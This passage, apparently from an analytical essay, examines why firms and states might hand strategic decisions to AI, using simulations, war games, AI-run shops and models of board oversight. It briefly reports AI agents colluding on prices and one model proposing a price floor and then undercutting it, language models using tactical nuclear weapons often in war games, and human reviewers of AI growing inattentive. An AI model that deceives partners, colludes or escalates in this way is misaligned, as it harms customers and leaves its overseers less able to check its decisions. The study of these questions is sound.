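The conclusion also changes if both firms use software that sets prices by a formula based on the rival's price. Suppose each firm's formula is 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both then charge 1.5, the price they would choose if they colluded, and each earns 1.5. Neither gains by charging less, because the other's software would cut its price in response. A slow firm facing a rival that reprices instantly earns only 1.125, so it would do better by automating too. But many other prices are stable under such formulas, so the model doesn't predict that firms will settle on 1.5.

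In this version, delegation is profitable because it commits the firm to a response in advance. The formula would deter a rival from cutting its price even if prices changed only once a week. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a military equivalent imagined by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. In his alternative Cuban missile crisis, the American ships blockading the island carry weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Soviet leaders believed this, they would know that only they could prevent a clash, though Horowitz doubts that the Americans could have convinced them that the weapons were in control. In both cases the reason to delegate is neither speed nor judgement, so the test of an extra week doesn't identify it.

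### Flash war

Automated rules can also combine to produce results that nobody chose. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers who each priced a book by multiplying the other's price, one by 0.9983 and the other by about 1.27. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book was eventually listed at nearly $24 million. Nobody had to buy it, and the sellers could reset the price.

In a flash crash, trading software helps send share prices plunging within minutes, as happened in the United States in May 2010. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces would escalate a conflict in a similar way.

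His argument starts with small decisions. One side lets software fire on incoming missiles and drones because people react too slowly, and the other side does the same to keep up. Each has tested its software against guesses about the enemy's, since neither will share its code. When the forces meet, one system might mistake a defensive manoeuvre for an attack and fire, and the other would fire back. The forces would then be acting faster than their leaders could decide, so a skirmish could become a war before either government had decided to go to war.

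This can happen even if both governments delegate only the choice of targets and leave the decision to go to war to their leaders. The leaders no longer have time to make that decision, which gives each government a reason to automate it as well. Regulators can halt trading on stock markets, but Scharre points out that states at war would have to agree such limits among themselves.

Flash war remains a hypothesis, and the comparison with markets is limited. A trade takes effect almost at once, while ships, aircraft and troops take time to reach each other however fast their software is. Cyber forces don't have that delay. The Economist's *Once were warriors*, a review of one of Scharre's books, accepts that weapons that respond on their own to a cyber-attack carry some risk of escalation. A fast cyber exchange could also set off a slower war, for example if it damaged a missile-warning network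 and a government took this as the start of a nuclear strike.

Automated defences are mixed evidence about pressure from speed. Armed forces have had them for four decades but have seldom used them in fully automatic mode, so the desire for speed has not quickly led to automation in the rest of war. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, people stopped them, and Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version could have gone on to shoot down many more.

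People can have less time to decide even where they keep the final say. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that AI can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, which makes it doubtful how much control the person approving the strike still has.

### Strategic decisions that cannot wait

Speed pressure may not affect most of the decisions that the cautious order leaves until last. A decision whose results take years to appear, such as a takeover, rarely suffers from another week's thought, and deciding within an hour saves little if lenders, lawyers and competition authorities need months. Where speed does matter, as with prices and missile launches, results appear within minutes or days, so organisations can build up a record of how well software handles these decisions. On this view, speed makes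 organisations move through the early steps of the order faster, but only pressure from better judgement could make them take the last steps too soon.

This seems right for most mergers and research programmes, though it rests on examples, not on a count of how many strategic decisions are urgent. Quick results also don't guarantee that a system is safe when it is first used, and a crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft can't undo the loss even if it learns of the mistake within the hour. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and a US Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

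Nuclear launch is the strongest counterexample. Few decisions have higher stakes or are harder to reverse, and the pressure to delegate this one comes almost entirely from speed. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had little time to decide what to tell his superiors, who would have had only minutes to order a counterattack. He thought there was about an even chance that the alarm was real, but a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, so he reported a malfunction. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

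The strength of that pressure depends partly on a country's weapons. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz argues that leaders who doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear systems. Leaders whose forces could survive one would be able to wait. AI that only advised leaders could also help. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre accepted that faster and more reliable warning could give them more time to decide, whereas a flash war would leave them less.

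Businesses face milder pressure from speed. Suppose a retailer's software can commit to a takeover within an hour, and the retailer makes the target's owners a generous offer that expires that evening. A rival whose board needs a week loses the deal, even if its judgement is better. A rule that every bid must stay open for a month would remove this pressure without stopping anyone from using AI.

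Automating the work that leads up to a decision can increase the pressure to speed up the decision too. If analysts need five months to study a takeover target and the board needs one month to decide, skipping the board saves a sixth of the time. If software cuts the analysis to a day, the board's month accounts for nearly all the delay. The takeover is no easier to check than before, but a rival that skips its board can now finish about thirty times as fast as a company that waits for one.

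## How well AI makes strategic decisions in tests

A board that has months to consider a takeover gains little from AI's speed, so it has a reason to delegate the decision to AI only if AI would choose better than its directors. Researchers have tested this by having AI systems run simulated companies, debate as a board of directors, lead nuclear-armed states in war games and manage real shops.

### Tests against people

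In the best-known comparison, which ran from February to July 2024, University of Cambridge researchers had 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o each manage a simulated car company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) explains that the game used real data on prices, car sales and shocks such as Covid-19, and that one of the researchers had founded the firm that designed it. The human players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Each simulated year offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to raise the company's market value and keep their jobs for as long as possible. A virtual board tracked several performance measures and could dismiss them.

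The researchers then compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers. GPT-4o did better on almost every measure, including, according to TechSpot, profitability, product design, stock control and pricing. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner than any of the students. GPT-4o had pursued short-term growth and profit, and it adapted badly when the game introduced a pandemic slump. The managers made a similar mistake. TechSpot reports that they lasted longer than GPT-4o but not as long as the students.

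Survival was one of the game's two aims, so GPT-4o did not clearly win. AI developers have since replaced GPT-4o several times, so its trouble with shocks is weak evidence about current models.

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same agenda and business problem to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. Human experts and AI assessors rated each board on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, fairness of process and the chair's performance. The AI board did better in almost every way, but worse on the informal and personal side of a board's work. Assessors said the human boards went back and forth over their options, while the AI board reached clear resolutions with next steps.

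All eight headings describe a meeting and its conclusions. Nobody carried out the decisions, so nobody knows which board would have made more money. A clear, well-sourced resolution to buy the wrong retailer could score highly. Chatbots are also good at producing tidy documents full of figures, and the AI assessors may have favored text like their own. The experiment tested one AI board on one case, so it can't show how well the result would apply to other problems.

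Military tests have the same difficulty. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts faced a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. But the crisis never happened, so the study can't show whose choices would have turned out better.

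### Tests against other software

Other researchers compare AI with a mathematical ideal or with other AI systems. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models run firms in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

In a simple invented case, two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. But either firm could then earn 20.25 by raising its own output to 4.5, so the arrangement is hard to keep.

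The firms in Deshpande and Jacobson's market also chose how much to invest in cutting their costs. The models saw the results of earlier rounds but not the equations behind them. Against an opponent that always played the equilibrium, GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 rounds on average. GPT-4o found it in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

In nine runs of 300 rounds, two copies of GPT-4 playing each other held back output, sometimes to half the equilibrium level. Average prices were from 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium, and profits were usually higher too. With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices up without an agreement. They argue that the models did it deliberately, partly because the two-firm market would have returned to equilibrium in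 about three rounds if both firms had switched to their best replies. That shows the models could have reached equilibrium, but it doesn't explain why they didn't.

GPT-4 only matched an opponent that already knew the best strategy, and the extra profit came when both firms delegated, at their customers' expense, so neither result is an advantage over a rival. In the earlier two-firm example, the extra profit would raise what each retailer earns if both delegate, but not the lone delegator's gain, g, or the holdout's loss, l. No people took part, and human managers might also learn to hold back output.

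In Payne's study, three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, including one each against a copy of themselves. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

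Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4. Each win is another model's loss, so the win rates must average 50% however well the models play, and they can't show whether any of the models would do better than a person. They are also weak evidence for ranking the models, because a player with no advantage would win at least 8 of 12 games about 19% of the time.

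The ranking also depended on whether a game had a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight with a deadline. A government that chose its AI based on the open-ended results would have picked Claude, which lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2. Payne warns that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the reversal.

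Winning these games is also a poor guide to what a state should want. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Two games ended with a knockout nuclear strike on the final turn, which still counted as a win. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. In two other games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. Payne reports that in 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several earlier models tended to escalate.

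The newest models have been tested in business simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, run by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, an AI manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year and has to handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor for all three, then undercut it shortly afterwards. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended up with the most money, $11,182.

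The human benchmark on the original Vending-Bench was $844, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, while the best models of the time averaged thousands of dollars. This suggests that AI can beat a person at a long, repetitive business game, but the two versions of the test differ too much to compare $844 with the newer figure.

### Shops with real customers

Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In 2025 Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it managed stock and set prices. It lost money, and The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a fraction of their value. The business became profitable in a second phase, with newer models, more elaborate software and branches in New York and London, but Anthropic joked in its report that the shop was expanding abroad before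 it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

A trial in a newspaper's offices went worse. Futurism reports that one AI agent ran a kiosk while another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

The longest test of an AI in charge of an ordinary shop began in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's models, $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired the staff. After about five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much.

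The full loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. The remaining balance and the shop's takings imply that Luna spent about $60,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Rent and AI costs would leave only about $2,500 of the $60,000 for stock and the wages of three employees, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately.

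Some of Luna's choices were poor. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal. Luna did so only because Andon Labs had asked it to look up the policy and assess the worker. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that another agent, at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

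The test had no comparable shop run by a person, and a person might also have lost money at the San Francisco site, since five months of takings cover little more than half the rent. Andon Labs' founders made the decision that was hardest to reverse when they signed a three-year lease, which commits them to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's whole budget. Luna's main strategic choice was what kind of shop to open, and the test can't separate the effect of that choice from those of location, pricing and staffing.

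### Why a good score may not carry over

The simulations can rank players because each one quickly produces a score. This means they test decisions that resemble strategic ones but can be checked. In the Cournot market, GPT-4 needed an average of 30 rounds to find the best strategy against a rival that never changed its own. A retailer considering a takeover can't make the same choice 30 times, and its rivals and customers will change while it learns.

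Good test scores are therefore better evidence for delegating prices and stock orders than for delegating takeovers. Judges can rate a takeover plan without waiting years for the result, as they did in the board experiment, but their ratings are only as good as their ability to tell a good takeover from a bad one. To find out whether AI chooses better takeovers, somebody has to track how its takeovers turn out.

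### How many takeovers it would take

Suppose every takeover either succeeds or fails, a retailer can tell which after one year, and its board's takeovers succeed exactly half the time. An AI whose takeovers succeeded 55% of the time would be worth having. How many of the AI's takeovers would the retailer need to see before it could tell that the AI was better than the board?

Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and ask for an 80% chance of finding one that is. By a standard approximation, the number of decisions needed is

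n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 783

The figures 1.96 and 0.842 set the two error rates, and 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

| AI's true success rate | Takeovers needed | Years at three a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 261 |
| 60% | 194 | 65 |
| 70% | 47 | 16 |
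| 80% | 20 | 7 |

A retailer that makes three takeovers a year would have 30 results after a decade. An AI with a true success rate of 55% has a 36% chance of succeeding in 15 or fewer of them, which would make it look no better than the board. An AI with no advantage has a 29% chance of succeeding in 17 or more. If the retailer initially thought the AI was equally likely to have a 55% or a 50% success rate, seeing exactly 17 successes, about what the better AI should produce, should make it only about 56% confident that the AI was better.

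These assumptions are generous. It is rarely clear within a year whether a takeover has succeeded, and the retailer doesn't know its board's true success rate. To estimate both rates from experience, it would need about 1,565 decisions by the AI and as many by the board. The AI would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers now replace their models within months. A ten-year record would mostly describe software that nobody still used, and an advantage that lasted only a year or two would be gone before anyone could measure it.

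Firms could learn faster by pooling their results. If 261 retailers each made three takeovers with the same software, they would have 783 results soon after the first year. But they would have to report their failures as well as their successes, and a recession could make many of the takeovers fail at once, so the results would be weaker evidence than 783 independent ones.

The tests therefore don't establish whether AI has a modest advantage in strategic decisions. Newer models do well at long business games with clear rules. A large advantage, such as choosing well 80% of the time, would show up within a few years of use, but a careful firm could use AI for a generation without learning whether AI gave it an advantage of five percentage points.

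### Acting on a belief that nobody can check

Boards may adopt AI before there is proof that it makes good decisions. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, in which INSEAD and Wharton researchers describe their experiment, cites a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom thought AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. This is a modest claim, because it compares AI with a board's weakest member and concerns only advice. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further in October 2025, when it appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director. The article's summary predicts that companies that bring AI into their governance will outpace those that don't, but the experiment didn't measure any company's performance.

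Poor results don't necessarily weaken expectations that AI will run companies. Entrepreneur reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the San Francisco shop proves businesses shouldn't give AI full control. But according to The Free Press Journal, he also told Business Insider that he expects AI to run companies completely in the future.

The earlier example of two retailers shows how a mistaken belief could last. Suppose AI gives no advantage, so g and l are both 0, but both retailers believe that g and l are 20. Both delegate, and each earns 25, the same as it would have earned if the advantages had been real. If one retailer returned its takeover decisions to its board, it would earn 40, but it expects to earn only 20, so it doesn't try.

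The mistake is easier to notice if one retailer delegates well before the other. The first would earn 35 instead of the 55 it expected, and its rival could learn from the shortfall before following. Even this gap might be hard to see, because real profits vary for many other reasons. If both retailers delegate at once, neither gets this warning.

If lenders and shareholders expect companies that use AI to win, they may charge other companies more for capital. Suppose that this costs a company 20 once its rival has delegated its takeover decisions to AI. The company would then earn 20 by waiting and 25 by delegating too, so it would do better to delegate even if its directors knew that the AI chose no better than they did.

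## How much of the gain comes from advice alone

Competition would push a board to give its vote to an AI, rather than vote with the AI's advice, only if the company would otherwise lose a large part of the AI's potential benefit.

### Five sources of gain

AI could improve an organisation's decisions by finding better options, choosing better among them, acting faster, handling more decisions, or committing the organisation in advance to a response. Some of these gains are much easier to obtain than others when a person keeps the final say.

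AI that only advises can still provide almost all the gain from finding better options. A retailer's staff might know of ten possible takeover targets, and software that reads the accounts of every shop chain in the country might find a better eleventh. The board gets the full benefit by voting to buy it. *Behavioural feasible set* describes software that helps in similar ways by sorting incoming cases so that managers see the important ones first, condensing long documents, and letting managers test how a plan would fare under different assumptions. All of this happens before anyone decides, so the software needs no authority over the decision.

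Advice from software brings its full gain only if the person knows when to follow it. Suppose the board must pick the better of two takeover targets. Alone it succeeds 50% of the time, and the software succeeds 60% of the time. A board that always follows the software gains all ten percentage points. If it overrules the software one time in five, without knowing which recommendations are wrong, it succeeds 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time and keeps six of the ten points. Overruling helps only if the software is wrong in more than half of the cases where the board overrules it. Directors may manage this when they have information the software lacks, such as that the target's founder is about to leave. But the results of a takeover take so long to appear that directors would struggle to learn whether they were right to overrule the software.

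Speed is harder to keep when AI only advises. Two directors on call could approve a decision within an hour instead of the week a full board needs, but nobody can approve a response in time to a cyber-attack that lasts seconds. The gain from handling more decisions also shrinks, because an organisation that wants a person to approve each decision can make only as many as its people can read. A manager can write the refund policy and let the software apply it, but then the software decides each refund.

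Keeping the right to refuse undermines commitment. In Horowitz's imagined blockade of Cuba, automatic weapons deter Soviet ships because no American can stop them from firing. If a captain could stop them, Soviet leaders might gamble that he would.

### What authority adds

In the earlier example of two retailers, suppose both can buy the same software, and a retailer that uses it only for advice captures a share *a* of the gain of 20. If its rival delegates, the rival's remaining advantage is 20(1 − *a*). Delegating still costs a retailer 15, so it is worthwhile only if 20(1 − *a*) is more than 15, which means *a* is below one quarter.

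| Share of the gain that advice captures | What authority adds | Lone delegator earns | Rival using advice earns | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 55 | 20 | Both delegate |
| 10% | 18 | 53 | 22 | Both delegate |
| 25% | 15 | 50 | 25 | Either choice pays the same |
| 50% | 10 | 45 | 30 | Both use advice |
| 80% | 4 | 39 | 36 | Both use advice |

Each retailer earns 50 if both use advice and 25 if both delegate. Advice that captures only half of the gain is therefore enough to end the prisoner's dilemma without a rule or promises between the retailers.

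The threshold rises with the size of the gain. If the AI's advantage were 60 instead of 20, authority would add 60(1 − a), and keeping the vote would be better only if advice captured more than three quarters of the gain. As AI improves, a board that keeps its vote must therefore capture a larger share of the gain through advice to keep up.

The answer changes for a fast, high-volume decision. Suppose the retailer sets 10,000 prices a day, and each contributes equally to the gain of 20. If staff can properly review 500 prices a day, advice captures 5% of the gain, and authority adds the other 19. Mistakes are cheaper too, because a wrong price lasts only a day. If delegating costs the retailer 3 instead of 15, keeping the final say is better only if staff can review more than 8,500 prices a day. Staff could review the most important products first, but even if those 500 prices accounted for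 half of the gain, authority would still add 10.

The cautious order delegates pricing early, which is also in the retailer's self-interest. The two conflict when a valuable decision must be made too quickly for a person to review it. If a takeover offer expires before any director can look at it, advice alone gains nothing (a is zero), so giving the AI authority adds the full 20, which is more than the cost of 15.

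### People deciding with AI

Experiments can estimate how much of the gain advice captures, at least for decisions with known answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from the early 2020s that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and better than people alone where people were stronger. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the first case is probably more common now.

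*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar result from a more recent fact-checking experiment, in which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that leaving the whole decision to AI worked better than combining people and AI. Fact-checking is more like deciding refunds than deciding takeovers, because there are many claims to check and somebody can look up whether each one is true. The experiment is good evidence that involving people can worsen a stronger system's results on such tasks, but the cautious order already places these tasks early.

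Business advice is closer to a board's work. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could message with questions, and compared them with owners who had none. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those who had been struggling did worse. The owners decided what to ask and which suggestions to follow, so the value of the advice depended on the person receiving it. No group let the AI run the business, so the experiment can't show whether giving it that authority would have helped the struggling owners or hurt them more.

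People's reactions to a strong adviser can also cancel part of its benefit. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several studies of this. Guan and colleagues (2025) showed that the machine that is most accurate on its own may not produce the best results when people work with it. Lu and Tomlin (2025) showed that managers who receive a machine's demand forecasts may put less effort into their own. An organisation that relies on its people to gather information may therefore do best with a less reliable AI, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* notes that it could sensibly limit its investment in reliability for that reason. A rival that delegates completely has no such reason, so it could adopt the more reliable system.

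We can't tell from these results how much of the gain in a takeover would come from advice alone. Directors often have information that software lacks, from talking to the seller or knowing their own staff, which should help them. But nobody can give them the quick feedback that lets a fact-checker learn when to trust the AI.

### How advice becomes authority

The main objection to relying on advice is that software can gain real authority while the board keeps its vote. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority explains how. A boss has the formal right to choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous. If she has studied them, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, picking blindly is dangerous, so she does better to accept a subordinate's proposal as long as their interests overlap enough. The subordinate then has real authority, and the boss's right to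 refuse is worth little because she doesn't know when to use it.

Software that shortlists takeover targets can take the subordinate's place. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, describes the same situation for a recruiter given a shortlist, a credit officer given a risk score and a procurement director given a ranked list of suppliers.

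The board may not control the software's priorities either. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements compared versions of an open-weight model (one with published internal settings) from before and after alignment. Alignment is the training that steers a model towards its maker's values. Across 20 scenarios with two options each, the aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a good reason to. Alignment also changed how much weight the model gave to different groups with a stake in a decision. A retailer can reword its instructions but can't retrain a model it rents, so part of its takeover strategy may come from its software supplier. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the retailer relies on the software and the software's maker limits what the software will recommend. His scenarios were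 simple, and a company that trains and runs its own model would face fewer such limits.

### Why careful review gets more expensive

A board could pay someone to check the software properly, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argue that this gets harder as the software improves. A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking, so the pay needed to keep her careful rises steeply. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it.

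In an invented example, a careful check takes a reviewer $1,000 worth of effort and catches 80% of the software's mistakes, while a careless check takes no effort and catches none. An uncaught mistake costs the company $1 million. The company can see whether the decision turned out right but not how hard she worked, so it pays her a bonus for right decisions. It can't fine her or recover the bonus by cutting her salary.

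If the software errs with probability p, careful work raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.8p, so the bonus must be at least $1,000 ÷ (0.8p).

| Software's error rate | Bonus needed | Average loss that careful review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,500 | $80,000 |
| 1% | $125,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,250,000 | $800 |

The company pays the bonus nearly every time, because the decision is nearly always right. At a 10% error rate, the review is well worth its cost. At 1%, the company would pay about $125,000 to prevent $8,000 of losses, so it won't, even though the check itself takes only $1,000 of effort. At 0.1%, the check isn't worth the effort even without the bonus.

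*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the cost of getting any effort at all grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Basing pay on something else can avoid this. For example, a retailer could put a deliberate mistake in one refund in ten and pay the reviewer $12,500 for each one she catches. Careful work would then earn her an average of $1,000 per refund checked, which is what it costs her.

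That remedy is hard to apply to takeovers. A company could plant a wrong figure in a takeover memo, but it can't plant a strategic judgement that it knows is wrong. Even the expensive bonus fails, because the company can't tell in time whether the decision was right. Directors have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputations and legal duties, but Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails.

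Bastani and Cachon expect companies to respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, by relying on AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Delaying or choosing less reliable AI would hurt a company more if it had a strong rival, so competition probably favours relying on AI entirely. Review takes less work if the AI is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know which work to check.

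Reviewers also need to stay capable of finding mistakes. *The Institutional Window* (2026) builds on a 2026 model by Singh and colleagues in which people gain skill from working on cases that the AI would get wrong and lose skill on cases they leave to it. The share of cases that people must work themselves, to keep their skill constant, is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's error rate, φ is the rate at which people gain skill and γ is the rate at which they lose it. If φ and γ are equal, people must work 67% of cases when the AI errs half the time, 91% when it errs 10% of the time and 99% when it errs 1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* applies this to radiology and concludes that a department wanting its doctors to be able to read scans unaided must have them read more than nine in ten without decisive help from the machine. That would waste most of the benefit of buying it.

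The result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing by checking an answer that is already right. If checking a right answer teaches half as much as working on a wrong one, the last two figures fall to about 65% and 66%. People would still need a lot of practice, but the amount would hardly rise as the AI improves.

### What the right to refuse is worth

Even a board that accepts every recommendation benefits from keeping its vote. If it loses faith in the software, it can stop following the recommendations at its next meeting without changing a law, a contract or the company's constitution. Stopping would be harder for a company that has given the software authority over its bids and built its bank payments and contracts around that authority. Keeping the vote doesn't let the board undo a merger it has already approved.

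The board's vote can also prevent disasters without improving ordinary choices. Directors who can't tell a 55% chance of success from a 50% chance may still notice that the software has recommended paying ten times what a company is worth. In the two-firm example, suppose that a few disastrous purchases account for 10 of the 15 that delegation costs a firm, and that directors reject those and approve everything else. The firm still gains 20 but loses only 5, for a net gain of 15. A rival that abolishes its board's vote also gains 20 but loses the full 15, for a net gain of 5.

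For slow decisions, then, competition gives a company little reason to abolish the board's vote, but it does give the company a reason to spend less on the staff and time directors need to make an informed choice. The danger in boardrooms is therefore mostly that directors will keep approving decisions but will no longer be able to spot even the disastrous ones.

There is evidence that this can happen to skilled people with the facts in front of them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the automated system had missed. They erred about 55% of the time when they could have checked the information needed to catch the mistake. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado also had the right to refuse. Boards have far more time than the pilots or the operator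 had, which should help, but only if they use it.

*The autonomy paradox* suggests that companies should record what the software ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result. Directors could go further and write down their preferred target before seeing the software's, which would show how often it changes their minds. They could also ask a second system from a different supplier to argue against the first. Park cites Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), who found that competition between opposing advocates limits the damage when each presents evidence selectively. But two systems trained on similar data might miss the same things.

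### One AI with a vote and one without

Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to its board as a voting director in September 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced in 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would observe its board meetings without a vote.

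SKAI's vote gives it less power than the title suggests. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI, so under a simple majority its vote matters only if the other seven split four to three. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a fund official said that the board considers three to seven items at each meeting and that SKAI gives a conclusion on each. After six meetings, or 18 to 42 items at that rate, SKAI had voted for practically all of them, as had the other directors. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news site Fergana that people would make the decisions and also write SKAI's instructions.

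The directors and SKAI may have agreed because the items were uncontroversial, because the directors followed SKAI, or because a system loaded with the board's past decisions tends to approve what the board would have approved anyway. Only the second explanation would mean that SKAI had gained real authority, and we can't tell from the votes whether it is the right one.

The fund's use of AI to prepare the board's papers may matter more than giving AI a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that in 2025 the board used AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. Software that writes the recommendation on a purchase could influence all seven human directors, whether or not it also has a vote. An observer without a vote, such as Aiden Insight, could have the same kind of influence. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases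 from domestic producers had risen 75% in nine months to 721 billion tenge, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). An ordinary analyst could have presented that figure, and the directors would presumably have believed it just as readily.

SKAI's vote has nonetheless caused the legal trouble. ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026 that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had told a shareholders' association that only a natural person can be a director. A later draft share-listing document for the state railway, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, still lists SKAI on the fund's board, but as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The regulator's objection would not apply to software that only drafts recommendations, even if directors approved every one.

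The fund expects AI to do much more. Its then chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. Taking part could mean summarising a file or making a choice that a manager signs unread. Data on how often managers rejected the AI's recommendations, and what happened when they did, would better show who was deciding.

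## Whether the early delegator keeps its edge

If advice captures only part of the gain from AI, a company that gives AI the final say may pull ahead of one that doesn't. How much this matters depends partly on how long the lead lasts. An early delegator's edge is durable if a rival that later delegates the same decisions still trails. The edge was not durable in the earlier example of two retailers, because their advantages cancelled out as soon as both delegated.

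### Ways to keep a lead

An early delegator could stay ahead by learning from experience, collecting data that nobody else has, or locking in customers. It could also buy unique sites or companies, as a state might take territory. Its lead could compound if each gain made the next one easier, as AI developers expect when their systems help build better ones. Rivals can close the gap by copying the leader, buying the same software, or learning from the leader's mistakes.

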